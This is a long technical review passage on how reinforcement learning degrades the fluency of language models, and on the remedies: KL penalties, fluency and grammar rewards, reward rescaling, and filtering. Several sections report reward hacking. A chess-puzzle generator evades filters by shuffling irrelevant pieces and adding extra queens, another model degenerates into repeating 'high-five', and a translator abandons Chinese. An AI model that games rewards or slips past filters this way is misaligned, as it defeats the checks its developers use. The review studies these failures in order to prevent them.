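Lu and colleagues tested the method on a translation game. One model translates French captions into English, and a second translates that English into German. The score depends only on the German, so the pair can turn the English into a private code without lowering their score. The models had first learned from translated talks. In each round, the teachers trained on the task for 4,000 updates, and the English-writing student imitated its teacher for only 200. The German-writing student then had 300 updates to adapt to the new English.

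The task loss here serves as the reward loss, although Lu and colleagues passed an approximate gradient back through the English words instead of using REINFORCE. They compared their method with a fixed weighted sum, which they also call supervised self-play. The table gives the sum's weights as λ and shows the average log-probabilities of the English output converted to perplexities.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Perplexity of the English output |
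|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.7 | 29.4 | 12 |
| Task loss, English model frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 12 |
| Task loss only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 206 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 10 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 57 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 13 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.2 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 12 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 9 |

Training on the task loss alone halved the English BLEU score. For a caption about a man in a red race car, the drifted model produced "a man drives a old race of red race" and a string of full stops. Freezing the English model prevented this but lost nearly half the gain in German. Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English at its original level.

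### Why imitation can shed drift

Lu and colleagues attribute the result to a learning bottleneck. The student sees only a limited sample of the teacher's output and has little time to learn from it. It quickly learns regular patterns, which recur in many sentences, but learns little from an odd usage that appears in only a few. The student also starts from a model that still writes normal English, so it keeps that model's usage wherever it does not pick up the teacher's.

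Several of their tests support this account. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to that of the teacher it had just imitated. In a simpler game with an artificial language, longer imitation became harmful when the student learned the teacher's full probabilities for every word, which convey the quirks along with the main pattern, but not when it learned only from the teacher's greedy outputs. When the rounds stopped and ordinary task training continued, the drift returned at once, which suggests that each round removes drift without making the model resistant to it.

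The small number of updates may explain part of the effect, since 200 updates cannot take the student very far from where it started. But the student did change more than slightly, because its German score was 6 points higher than the frozen English model's. The length of the teacher's phase also matters. In the simpler game, the teacher had too little time to improve on the task during short phases, and its language had already drifted by the end of long ones. When every student was restarted from the original supervised model, the task score soon stopped rising.

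The resulting English is still flawed. For the race car, the model wrote "a man drives a old race of the red race", which no longer has the full stops but makes no more sense. The model also still invented words such as "datadon" when translating rare words. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between pairs of translations. They preferred seeded iterated learning to the weighted sum with a λ of 1 in about 62 per cent of comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they saw only the English, they tended to prefer the original supervised model to both.

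### The case against a fixed weighted sum

In the table above, a weighted sum with a λ of 1 comes close to seeded iterated learning. But the table shows each method when its German score was highest, and the weighted sum deteriorates later. In a second paper from the same year, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer. After about 150,000 updates, the weighted sum's English collapsed suddenly in repeated runs. Giving the supervised loss more weight only delayed the collapse, and it lowered the German score.

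Early in training, the gradients of the two losses were roughly at right angles, so progress on one hardly affected the other. When the English began to fail, the gradients started to point in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the human examples, which came from talks, and the captions used in the game, but they say the mechanism is unclear. Opposed gradients alone are weak evidence of a fault, because they also occur where the mixed loss is lowest.

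Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but it gave human translations a much lower probability than the weighted sum did, probably because the students never saw human text again after the start. To address this, supervised seeded iterated learning added the supervised loss on human examples to the teacher's training and left the student's imitation unchanged. It matched the other methods on German, had the best English BLEU score and did not collapse. It gave human text a higher probability than the original version did, though still lower than the weighted sum did. Adding human examples to the set that the student imitates worked less well. The results were unstable and depended heavily on the proportion of human text, perhaps because the student had to learn two styles of English at once.

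The best evidence for alternation therefore comes from long runs of small models on one game, and from a method that changes both what the model imitates and when it imitates. None of these studies compares plain alternation on human texts with a weighted sum at the equivalent λ. The two should behave almost identically when the phases are short, according to the calculation at the start of this section.

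Work on reasoning models has not settled whether alternating the two kinds of update is better than doing them in sequence. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) describes a method called ReLIFT, which collects the questions that are hardest for the model during reward training. Once there are enough for a batch, the model is trained on worked solutions in a supervised update. These updates are frequent early on and become rarer as the model improves. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) favours finishing all the supervised training before the reward phase. That order did poorly in the photograph game of Lowe and colleagues, but a method can be good for reasoning and bad for a model's command of human language.

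Even plain alternation has practical advantages. A developer can cap each gradient separately, as Lewis and colleagues did, so that a reward with large values cannot outweigh the human examples. Alternation also makes drift easier to detect, because the developer can test the model before and after each supervised block. If the blocks recover less and less of the lost fluency, the reward phases are too long. For a short run on human examples that match the task, a weighted sum is simpler and may do just as well. In a long run, or with human examples from a different kind of text, the late collapse is a good reason to try supervised seeded iterated learning.

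## Rewarding or enforcing natural language

Mixing and alternation leave the reward unchanged and use the supervised loss to limit its effect. Developers can also change the objective that reinforcement learning optimises, so that unnatural text scores lower. The most common way is to penalise the model for moving away from its supervised starting point. Other methods add a score for natural wording to the reward, or rescale the rewards so that none of them dominates.

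### A price for leaving the supervised model

The reference-model penalty subtracts β · (ln p(s) − ln p0(s)) from the reward of each sampled text s, where p is the model being trained and p0 is the frozen copy of the supervised model. A sample therefore loses reward if it has become much more likely since the reward phase began.

The optimum follows from the argument used earlier for the mixed loss: a little extra probability must be worth the same on every text. Here its worth on text i is r(i) − β · (ln p(i) − ln p0(i)) − β. Setting this equal to a constant gives

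p(i) = p0(i) · exp(r(i)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the frozen copy gives an unnatural text a probability of 0.0001, all other texts get the same score, and this one scores 0.1 higher.

| β | exp(0.1/β) | Probability of the unnatural text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.005 | 485 million | 99.998% |

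Halving β squares the factor in the middle column, so the text goes from rare to dominant within a narrow range of β. It reaches 50 per cent at a β of about 0.011. Initial rarity gives less protection than one might expect, because this threshold depends only on the logarithm of the text's starting probability. If the text had been ten thousand times rarer, it would still reach 50 per cent at a β of 0.0054.

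The formula also gives the reward gain above which a faulty text becomes more likely than a clean one. If the fault makes the text c nats less probable under the frozen copy, that threshold is β · c. For example, if the frozen copy makes a faulty ending a thousand times less likely than a proper one (6.9 nats), then at a β of 0.01 a reward gain of 0.07 is enough to make the faulty ending more likely.

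The example also quantifies the difference between this penalty, which depends on the model's own samples, and the supervised loss, which depends on human text. If the model moves half its probability to the unnatural text, the KL divergence rises to 3.9 nats, while the supervised loss again rises by 0.69. If the model drops one of two equally common natural phrasings, the supervised loss grows without limit, but the divergence is only 0.69 nats.

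### Training with and without the penalty

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, measured the penalty's effect. They released RL4LMs, a software library for reward training, and used it to train a small GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The model was given the start of a review and generated the next 48 tokens, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations. They trained the model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update.

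During training, a program adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near a set target, raising β by up to 4 per cent per update when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Three people rated each of 100 continuations per model.

| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Positivity (human) | Coherence (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
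| Supervised, on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| Reward with penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Reward without penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |

Without the penalty, the model learned to write stock praise whatever the review was about. One continuation repeats "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" several times. The number of word pairs that occurred only once in the whole output fell from about 45,000 to 31,000.

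The penalty prevented most of this, but it also removed two thirds of the gain in sentiment. Without the penalty, coherence fell by 0.3 points, which is less than the gap of about 0.5 between untrained GPT-2 and the writers of the original reviews, who scored 4.13. The penalty also did not eliminate stock phrases. One continuation from a model trained with it reads "A must see. Highly recommend. Highly recommend!"

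The results give little indication of where the loss of fluency begins, because targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 gave perplexities between 33.1 and 33.8, and the next setting had no penalty.

The way the reward was distributed among tokens mattered nearly as much as the penalty. Ramamurthy and colleagues usually reduced the credit by 5 per cent for each step back from the end, so the first of 48 tokens received about 9 per cent of the reward but was still penalised in full for its own improbability. When they gave every token full credit, perplexity rose from 33.5 to 41.0 even with the penalty in place. A β that is safe in one program may therefore be too low in another.

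The penalty's usefulness also depends on the quality of the frozen copy. In a second task, the model had to write a sentence containing a given set of words. The pretrained model, T5, did this badly. When training began from T5 and penalised distance from it, the new model learned to repeat its input, and subtracting a point for copying did not fix this. With a reward for word overlap, the outputs used only 80 per cent of the required words. Starting from a supervised model and measuring the penalty from it raised the figure to 98 per cent. The supervised model had used 94 per cent before reward training. In human ratings, however, reward training brought no improvement over supervised training on this task.

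The same researchers tried enforcing natural wording as well as rewarding it. Their algorithm, NLPO, keeps a recent copy of the model and, at each step, blocks very unlikely words by allowing only the smallest set of tokens that holds 90 per cent of that copy's probability. With the penalty in place, people rated the coherence of NLPO's continuations at 3.49 and PPO's at 3.46, which is no real difference. Without the penalty, both algorithms scored 3.16. The copy is probably too recent to help, because it refreshes every few updates and the list of permitted words therefore drifts along with the model.

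### A language model inside the reward

Writing out the KL divergence shows that the penalised objective has two parts:

E[r(s)] − β · KL(p ‖ p0) = E[r(s) + β · ln p0(s)] + β · H(p)

H(p) is the model's entropy, so the penalty is equivalent to adding a language-model score and a bonus for variety to the reward. If a developer adds the score but not the bonus, the best policy puts all probability on the one text with the highest total reward. This may be part of why Hosking and Riedel's model repeated a single phrase when they trained it on a language-model reward alone.

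Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied such a score in the French–English–German translation game that Lu and colleagues later used. The English-writing model's reward was the log-probability that the German-writing model assigned to the correct German sentence. They added to this the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model and, in some runs, a network's score for how well the message fit the photograph. They also included an entropy bonus. They limited each message to the length of its French source because messages had grown very long through repetition without a limit.

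| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| English model frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With image score | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With language model (Wikipedia) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With language model (captions) | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| With Wikipedia model and image score | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| With caption model and image score | 26.2 | 27.9 |

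The language model repaired most of the damage and also improved the German, so making the English more natural did not hurt performance on the task. The choice of language model mattered more than the photographs. Training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia text raised English BLEU by 3.4 points, while adding the image score raised it by 2.0 or 1.2. Scores varied by one or two points between repeated runs, but Lee and colleagues found the effect of the image score statistically significant with every language model they tried.

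BLEU mixes grammar with meaning. To separate them, the researchers checked whether each word in a set of human translations appeared in the model's version.

| Training | "to" | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| With language model | 55% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| With language model and image score | 62% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

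The language model score brought back the small grammatical words but almost none of the nouns and verbs, and it made adjectives rarer. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the model without the extra scores wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table". With the language model score, it wrote a nearly normal sentence that left out the colour. With the image score as well, it wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

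Using common words is the easiest way to get a high language-model score. Training on task reward alone had made the most frequent words too rare, but adding the language-model score made them too frequent. The text generator also began inserting quotation marks, which are common in the texts used to train language models but rare in captions. Without the image score, the messages scored slightly better on Englishness than with it, but they were further from the human translations.

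A language model also cannot detect a change in what a word means. In one run on the task reward alone, the pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". "A punk sitting on a rock" is fluent English, so a fluency score would not penalize it. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps less often with the language model and not at all once they added the image score. Texts that describe nothing visible would need a check on meaning that doesn't rely on photographs, such as the reconstruction reward in the sentiment-rewriting experiment described earlier.

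Lee and colleagues got worse results when the language model scored each word separately instead of whole sentences, perhaps because a frequent reward for fluency drew training away from the task reward, which came only at the end. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, scored each word and got good results. Their models rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment, and each token receives separate rewards for style, content and fluency, with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. The fluency reward is the token's probability under a language model, not the logarithm, so even the rarest name can lose no more than 0.5.

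Human ratings of fluency for Upadhyay and colleagues' best model rose from 3.87 to 4.64 out of 5 during reward training. But the rating of another model, which had first learned only to copy its input, fell from 4.67 to 3.52 with the same rewards. Its copies were fluent because people had written the sentences, and it had to stop copying to change the sentiment. The researchers did not run the training without the fluency reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed to either result.

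### A learned score for grammar

A language model measures how expected a text is, which is only loosely related to grammar. A classifier can learn to tell good sentences from bad ones directly, using examples of both. Human captions provide the good sentences, but the bad ones need another source.

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, made examples of disfluent text by damaging human captions. They wanted more detailed captions than CIDEr encourages, so they rewarded their captioner with CLIP-S, an image-matching score from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text from the web. CLIP never learned to model language, and the captions soon degenerated. One described rows of planes outside a terminal window and ended "motion position area motionn".

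To correct this, the researchers damaged human captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They attached a small classifier to CLIP's text encoder and trained the two together to tell the original captions from the damaged ones, while continuing CLIP's original training in matching captions to images. The new reward was twice the CLIP-S score plus the classifier's probability that the caption was grammatical. The last column below gives the share of captions for which a retrieval program ranked the right image first.

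| Reward | CIDEr | Right image first |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% |
| CLIP-S and CIDEr | 124.6 | 24.4% |

Adding the grammar score recovered much of the lost overlap with human captions and kept about two thirds of the gain in retrieval. The caption for the planes became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which is clumsy but readable. Adding CIDEr instead kept the captions close to human ones but lost most of the extra detail.

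Human raters preferred the new captions to the CIDEr-trained model's in 51 per cent of comparisons and preferred the CIDEr-trained model's in 31 per cent. The margin over the supervised model was narrower, at 49 to 42 per cent. The raters judged the captions overall and on how they described backgrounds, objects, attributes and relations, but they were not asked about grammar. The evidence that the grammar score improved grammar therefore consists of overlap scores and examples.

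Random damage may also differ from the mistakes that reward training produces. Moratelli and colleagues, whose repetition measure appeared earlier, collected those mistakes. Their method, Self-Cap, has three steps.

1. Train one captioner on CLIP-S and another on a related image-matching score, PAC-S, until both write badly, and save their captions.
2. Fine-tune CLIP on batches in which each image has to match its human caption rather than other images' captions or any of the saved bad ones.
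3. Use the improved CLIP as the only reward for a new captioner.

The reward has no separate grammar term. A broken caption simply counts as a poor match for the image.

With one of the image encoders tested, the average caption contained 11.2 repeated words after training on CLIP-S, 2.6 after training on Self-Cap and 1.5 after supervised training. Retrieval remained better than after supervised training, with the right image ranked first for 47 per cent of captions instead of 25 per cent.

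They also compared sources of bad captions for step 2. The final captioner reached a CIDEr score of 41.2 with randomly damaged captions, 81.4 with the captioners' own mistakes, and 60.4 with a mix of both. Grammar may not explain all of this difference, but the result makes sense because word shuffling produces errors that a trained captioner would hardly ever make, while a real mistake like "in the background of the background area area", from one of the PAC-S captions, is hard to invent.

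Self-Cap's lead over the classifier of Cho and colleagues is much less clear. With the same image encoder, the two had almost equal CIDEr scores, 72.0 and 71.0, and Self-Cap produced slightly more repetition. Neither method protects against a fault that first appears after the scorer has finished training. Hosking and Riedel updated their discriminator throughout the run, which could help it catch new faults, but they got their least fluent questions that way.

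### Keeping one reward from drowning out the others

When a reward has several parts, their scales matter. GRPO adds the parts together, subtracts the average total for the group of samples and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. A part that varies a lot between samples therefore largely determines which samples score highest. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the final training signal is its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the model hardly learns from the first reward.

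To fix this, they rescale each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Both correlations then become 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the original scales.

Researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Text that was notChinese scored high on readability, and the readability score varied more than the accuracy score, so ordinary GRPO trained the model to stop translating into Chinese. The researchers also tried using a language detector to apply a large penalty to any output that was not in Chinese. They measured overall quality by how often another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

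| Method | Not Chinese | Not Chinese, with penalty | Preferred | Preferred, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, failed in the same way. This is expected, because dividing the total by a single number does not change the balance between its parts.

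The language penalty was the more effective remedy for this particular fault: ordinary GRPO with the penalty produced less non-Chinese text than rescaling did without it. The same detector both imposed the penalty and counted the errors, which flatters the result, but the preference scores rose as well. Rescaling has a different advantage. It cut the wrong-language output before anyone had identified the problem, while a penalty needs a developer who has already seen the fault and can write a test for it. The two also work together. (The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a reward for language consistency, which a later section covers.)

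Rescaling treats every reward as equally important, so a developer who cares more about fluency than about readability still has to choose weights. When two rewards conflict, the model may learn nothing. Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference model that favours long answers with a reward for staying near a reference length, and training barely changed the text generator. They regard this as the right outcome. Rescaling is also risky for fluency scores in particular, because if all the samples in a group are almost equally fluent, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes meaningless differences count as much as large ones. Fixed scales, measured once before training, would avoid this, and in one test they prevented the wrong-language problem about as well as rescaling did. But the right scales differed between collections of text.

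No humans rated these translations. One of the Japanese examples from MO-GRPO is in the right language but still says that many people "work from home work".

### Two grammar rewards and ten human readers

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite English texts so that translation programs would handle them badly, which could yield harder tests for such programs. The reward included a classifier's estimate of grammatical acceptability and an error count from LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to keep the texts in good English. It also included scores for preserving meaning and length. Ten native German speakers with advanced English then rated the English texts from 1 to 100, without knowing which version was which.

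| Text | Grammar (human) | Naturalness (human) | Naturalness (language model) | Errors per text (LanguageTool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.75 | 67.10 | 81.97 | 3.45 |
| Rewritten before training | 74.79 | 64.43 | 91.75 | 1.06 |
| Rewritten after training | 67.13 | 60.01 | 87.22 | 1.36 |

Zogaj and colleagues compare the trained model's output with the original texts and call the 2.6-point change in grammar small. But rewriting alone had improved the grammar, so the fairer comparison is with the same model before reward training. By that comparison, reward training lowered grammar by 7.7 points and naturalness by 4.4, despite two grammar rewards.

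The automatic scores missed much of this. LanguageTool found fewer than half as many errors in the trained model's texts as in the originals, but people rated the grammar of the trained model's texts slightly lower. The language model used to rate naturalness scored both sets of rewrites above the originals, while people preferred the originals. This language model was an untrained copy of the one that wrote the rewrites, which may have biased it towards their style. The human readers may also have reacted to odd idioms that contain no grammatical error, such as "gets its mojo whacked", used of a beer brand.

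With more training, the grammar rewards failed completely. After 3,000 steps, the model rewrote "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" as "high-five" repeated seven times.

The published scores help explain why. The reward for difficulty was five times the drop in estimated translation quality. For this text it rose by 1.15, from about 0.4 at step 2,000 to about 1.5 at step 3,000. The reward for meaning was either +0.4 or −0.4 after weighting, so losing the meaning entirely could lower the total reward by at most 0.8. The repeated phrase therefore earned a higher total unless its grammar and length scores fell by more than 0.35 combined, and a grammar checker finds few errors in a correctly spelled "high-five" repeated many times.

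The training objective also included a KL penalty, but the paper does not give its weight. As written, the formula measures distance from the copy of the model that produced the latest samples instead of from the original model. Much like NLPO's list of permitted words, such a penalty slows each step but does not limit how far the model can eventually move from the original.

The researchers tracked the most common word pairs in the output alongside the reward. At step 2,000 the most common pair was "go to", with 30 occurrences, almost the same as in the original texts. By step 3,500 it was "high high", with 1,965. The researchers avoided this repetition in the published model by keeping the copy from step 2,000, although the translation scores were still moving in the direction they wanted.

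## Filtering training texts and choosing among outputs

Developers can remove broken sentences instead of lowering their reward. A filter is a rule or classifier that keeps bad texts out of the next step. It can clean the examples for supervised training, screen the samples that earn a reward (rollouts), select samples for a later round of supervised training, or check finished outputs before users see them. A filter that works at one of these stages can fail at another, especially during reinforcement learning, where getting past the filter raises the model's score.

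### Cleaning the supervised examples

Lan, Li and Dong (2017), in *Fluency-Guided Cross-Lingual Image Captioning*, wanted to train a model to caption photographs in Chinese but had only English captions, so they used a translation program to turn these into Chinese. Students judged a sample of the translations, and of the 6,593 on which two students agreed, they rated only 28 per cent fluent.

The researchers used these judgments to train a classifier that gives each sentence a probability of being fluent. It was strict. Of the test sentences it passed, 80 per cent were fluent, but it passed only 34 per cent of all the fluent ones. They then tried three ways of using its scores:

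- **Fluent only.** Train on sentences that score above 0.5. This left 2,350 of 30,000 sentences in one collection and 15,100 of 148,915 in a larger one.
- **Random inclusion.** Keep those sentences, and add each of the others to a training batch with a probability of twice its score. A sentence that scores 0.2 gets in 40 per cent of the time.
- **Weighted loss.** Train on everything, but multiply the loss on each sentence below 0.5 by its score.

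Raters scored the resulting captions from 1 to 5.

| Training sentences | Relevance (small set) | Fluency (small set) | Relevance (large set) | Fluency (large set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All translations | 3.18 | 4.12 | 3.06 | 4.21 |
| Fluent only | 2.67 | 4.76 | 2.58 | 4.74 |
| Random inclusion | 3.27 | 4.66 | 3.20 | 4.76 |
| Weighted loss | 3.23 | 4.66 | 2.96 | 4.68 |

All three methods raised fluency by about half a point, but the strict filter also lowered relevance by about the same amount. Given a photograph of a skateboarder in mid-jump, the model trained only on fluent sentences wrote in faultless Chinese that someone had climbed a rock wall. Clumsy translations still contain correct nouns and verbs, and discarding more than nine tenths of the data left too few examples of those words.

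The choice between the two gentler methods probably matters little. On average, random inclusion gives a doubtful sentence twice as much weight as the weighted loss does, yet its captions were at least as fluent. The raters were eight members of the laboratory, some of whom wrote the paper, and they scored only 100 images per collection, so small differences may be noise.

Lan and colleagues used no reward training, so their results concern only the model from which reward training would start. If that training included a reference-model penalty, a cleaner starting model would help only a little. At a β of 0.01, the reward gain needed to bring back a faulty ending rises by only 0.046 when the ending is made a hundred times rarer in the reference model.

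Bad fine-tuning examples can also disrupt the reward training that follows. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes this problem in developing two models that reason about images and text. The developers first fine-tuned the models on long reasoning traces. When many of these contained meaningless text, reward training became severely unstable or collapsed. The developers therefore removed traces with mixed languages, redundant thoughts or formatting errors.

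Elsewhere in the report, the developers describe a milder result, in which reward training still worked after fine-tuning on traces with repetition and inconsistent formatting, although clean traces made it steadier and led to better final scores. Both results could hold if the amount and type of noise matter, but the developers give no figures for either, so readers can't tell from the report how much noise is safe.

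### Filtering the samples that earn a reward

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a model learning to evade a filter. The model, a network that writes chess positions as strings of characters, was first trained on about 4.4 million puzzles from the website Lichess. In the reward phase, a position earned 1 if chess programs found that it had a single, counter-intuitive solution, 0 if it was legal but failed that test, and −2 if it was illegal.

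Training on the reward alone ruined the model, even with a small bonus for variety. After several hundred steps, nearly every position qualified because the model kept writing the same puzzle. Later it wrote mostly illegal positions. A larger bonus prevented the repetition but produced boards crowded with pieces, and the average reward never rose above zero.

The researchers then added filters one at a time, and a position that failed any of them lost its reward of 1.

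1. A filter on entropy rejected positions that the model had written with too little uncertainty. This slowed the collapse without stopping it.
2. A second filter compared each board with earlier successful ones and required several pieces to differ. With both filters, training was stable for the first time. But the model learned to move irrelevant pieces around while reusing the same tactic and the same solution.
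3. A third filter compared the solutions. With all three in place and well-chosen thresholds, training stayed stable for 5,000 steps.
4. The model also inflated its scores by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. More than 30 per cent of positions had more pieces of some type than a normal set. Removing the reward for these reduced them to about 5 per cent.

With the filters and a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, the share of positions that met the puzzle standard rose from 0.22 per cent to 2.5 per cent. In still longer runs, however, the model began to alternate between raising its reward and satisfying the filters.

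These are chess positions, so they apply to fluency only by analogy. The likely parallel is a filter that rejects any text with a repeated four-word sequence. A model could pass it by changing one word in each repetition, much as the chess model moved an irrelevant pawn. A filter on rewarded samples is part of the reward, so the threshold calculation for the mixed loss still applies, except that the threshold now depends on the highest-scoring unnatural text that passes the filter. Each good filter lowers that score and so raises the weight λ that a developer can safely use, but it doesn't protect against faults it doesn't test for.

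The variety bonus kept rewarding more disorder, while the entropy filter only withheld the reward below a fixed level. The same difference may apply to fluency. Models produce stock phrases when a language-model score is part of the reward. A minimum fluency score might avoid some of them, because a text would gain nothing by exceeding the minimum.

### What to do with a rejected sample

The effect of a filter also depends on how the training program treats rejected samples. Suppose a model writes four answers to a math question. One is correct and readable, one is correct but garbled, and two are wrong. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the program subtracts the group's average from each reward. The table shows the resulting weight on each answer, before any rescaling.

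| Treatment of the garbled answer | Readable, correct | Garbled, correct | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Remove it from the group | +0.67 | none | −0.33 |
| Count it in the average, but skip its update | +0.50 | none | −0.50 |
| Set its reward to 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without a filter, training reinforces the garbled answer as strongly as the readable one. Removing the answer or skipping its update prevents this but doesn't teach the model to avoid such text. Only penalizing the answer makes garbled text less likely. But if the penalty were larger, with a reward of −1 for the garbled answer, the average reward would be 0 and the wrong answers would have no effect on training.

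*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) describes training models to research questions using tools. If an answer is unfinished only because it reached the length limit, the program counts it in the average but skips its update, so the model isn't penalized for reasoning that may have been sound. A malformed tool request ends the attempt immediately and counts as a violation. Before the developers added that rule, a small model often collapsed after about 40 steps and produced large numbers of malformed requests.

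Discarding overlong answers during training can make them more common, as *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports for a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. Keeping those answers and giving them a negative reward reduced repetition.

To reduce messy working in correct answers, the same developers chose among the model's outputs instead of adding a penalty, which they feared the model would exploit. The program generates twice as many solutions as it needs. It keeps a random half of the wrong ones, to preserve a range of mistakes, and half of the correct ones, favouring those with few failed tool calls and a single well-formed answer. With ordinary training, the share of tool calls that failed in correct solutions had levelled off at about 10 per cent for one model and 15 per cent for a larger one. With selection, it kept falling. The answer checker penalises neither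 these errors nor bad prose, but nobody measured whether selection improved the wording.

A developer can also filter individual tokens as the model samples them. A setting called top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together hold a share p of the probability. Lowering p to 0.9, for example, keeps rare, odd words out of the training samples, but the GLM developers found that a lower p increased the risk of garbled text as training went on. Setting p to 1, which excludes nothing, eliminated that risk. They suspect that the model learns too little about rare tokens if it never samples them. This is plausible, since no reward can act directly on a token that never appears, but they did not test it.

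DeepSeek had a different experience with a related setting, the sampling temperature. In the last phase of reward training for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the company lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text. A lower temperature makes rare tokens rarer without excluding them, which may be why it did not cause the same trouble.

### Selecting samples for another round of supervised training

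Reward-trained models can generate their own supervised examples. Developers keep the best samples and train on them with the supervised loss, a procedure often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They filter only once per round, so the model cannot adapt to the filter step by step.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two such selections, the first of which supplied the starting examples. An earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, solved several thousand problems. A program kept the solutions that had correct answers and passed checks for repetition and mixed languages. Another model then rewrote these solutions in a more natural style and translated any passages in another language into the language of the question. People supplied examples of the style and checked the results.

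After a phase of reward training came a much larger selection:

1. For each problem, the reward-trained model wrote several solutions.
2. The developers kept only those with correct answers. Where a simple program could not check an answer, a language model compared it with the known solution.
3. They removed traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read".
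4. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, many of them from the training data of an earlier model.
5. They trained on the whole set for two or three passes, starting again from the original pretrained model.

Mathematics and code made up three quarters of the 804,745 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens each.

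Because of the fresh start in the last step, the reward's effects on the network's weights could reach the new model only through the selected texts. Seeded iterated learning uses a similar reset but much briefer imitation. DeepSeek's longer training depended more on the filters, since the new model could thoroughly learn any habit they missed. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical tasks, describes the same pattern with a broader check. The model writes four traces per question, and a second language model rejects those that are incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image.

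Checking only the answers would miss some harmful training texts. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that some programming sessions severely damaged a model retrained on them, even though the code had passed every test. Typically, the model had read a file in small chunks over dozens of nearly identical steps. The supervised loss covers every step, so one such session trains the model on nearly the same action dozens of times. The remedy was to reject any session with three identical actions in a row, or with 20 or more consecutive uses of a file-reading command.

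DeepSeek does not report a run without the readability filters, so their share of the improvement is unknown. The filters also did not prevent language mixing in the next reinforcement learning phase, so the developers included a reward there for keeping to one language.

### Choosing among finished outputs

Researchers can also use the reward only to choose which of the text generator's outputs people see, without changing the generator. Hosking and Riedel suggested this after their rewards had made generated questions less fluent. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared this approach with training the generator on a reward.

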